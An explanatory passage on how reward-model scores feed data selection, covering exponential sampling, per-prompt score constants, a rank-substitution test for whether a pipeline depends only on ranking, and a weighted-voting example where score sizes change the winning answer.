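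When items are sampled in proportion to the exponential of their scores, an item with a score of 1 is at most 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0. For scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the chances on a single draw are 32, 22, 26 and 20 percent, which is close to uniform. Multiplying the scores by ten keeps the ranking the same but raises the best item's chance to 86 percent. A developer who replaces one scorer with another that ranks the data identically could therefore get a very different training set.

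When responses to many prompts are pooled and sampled with probability proportional to the exponential of their score, adding 1 to the scores for one prompt makes each of its responses about 2.7 times as likely relative to the rest of the pool. A reward model's arbitrary constant for each prompt could therefore determine which prompts dominate the data. A constant shared by all prompts has no effect, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor.

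### A test for ranking-only uses

To test whether a program uses only the ranking, a team can replace each score with its rank among the candidates for the same prompt, giving the best candidate the highest number and tied candidates the same rank. If the program always makes the same decisions as before, it uses only the ranking, and metrics computed within prompts are enough. If its decisions change, the team can try ranks across the whole pool instead.

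| Use | Same result with ranks within each prompt? | Same result with ranks across the pool? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Yes | Yes |
| Training pairs of best and worst responses | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping the top 30 percent of a pool | No | Yes |
| Accepting answers above a fixed score | No | No |
| Stopping at a fixed score | No | No |
| Drawing data in proportion to exp(score) | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning on the scores | No | No |

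The test should cover the whole program, because a step before or after the selection may use the sizes of the scores. In weighted voting, for example, the program adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Three solutions with the same wrong answer and scores of 0.3 each beat a single right one with a score of 0.8. Cubing the scores first would keep their order, but the right answer would then win by 0.512 to 0.081. Kim and colleagues give a real case with 16 solutions to a competition problem. A simple verifier gave the highest score to the only correct solution, but weighted voting lowered that score because no other solution had the same answer.
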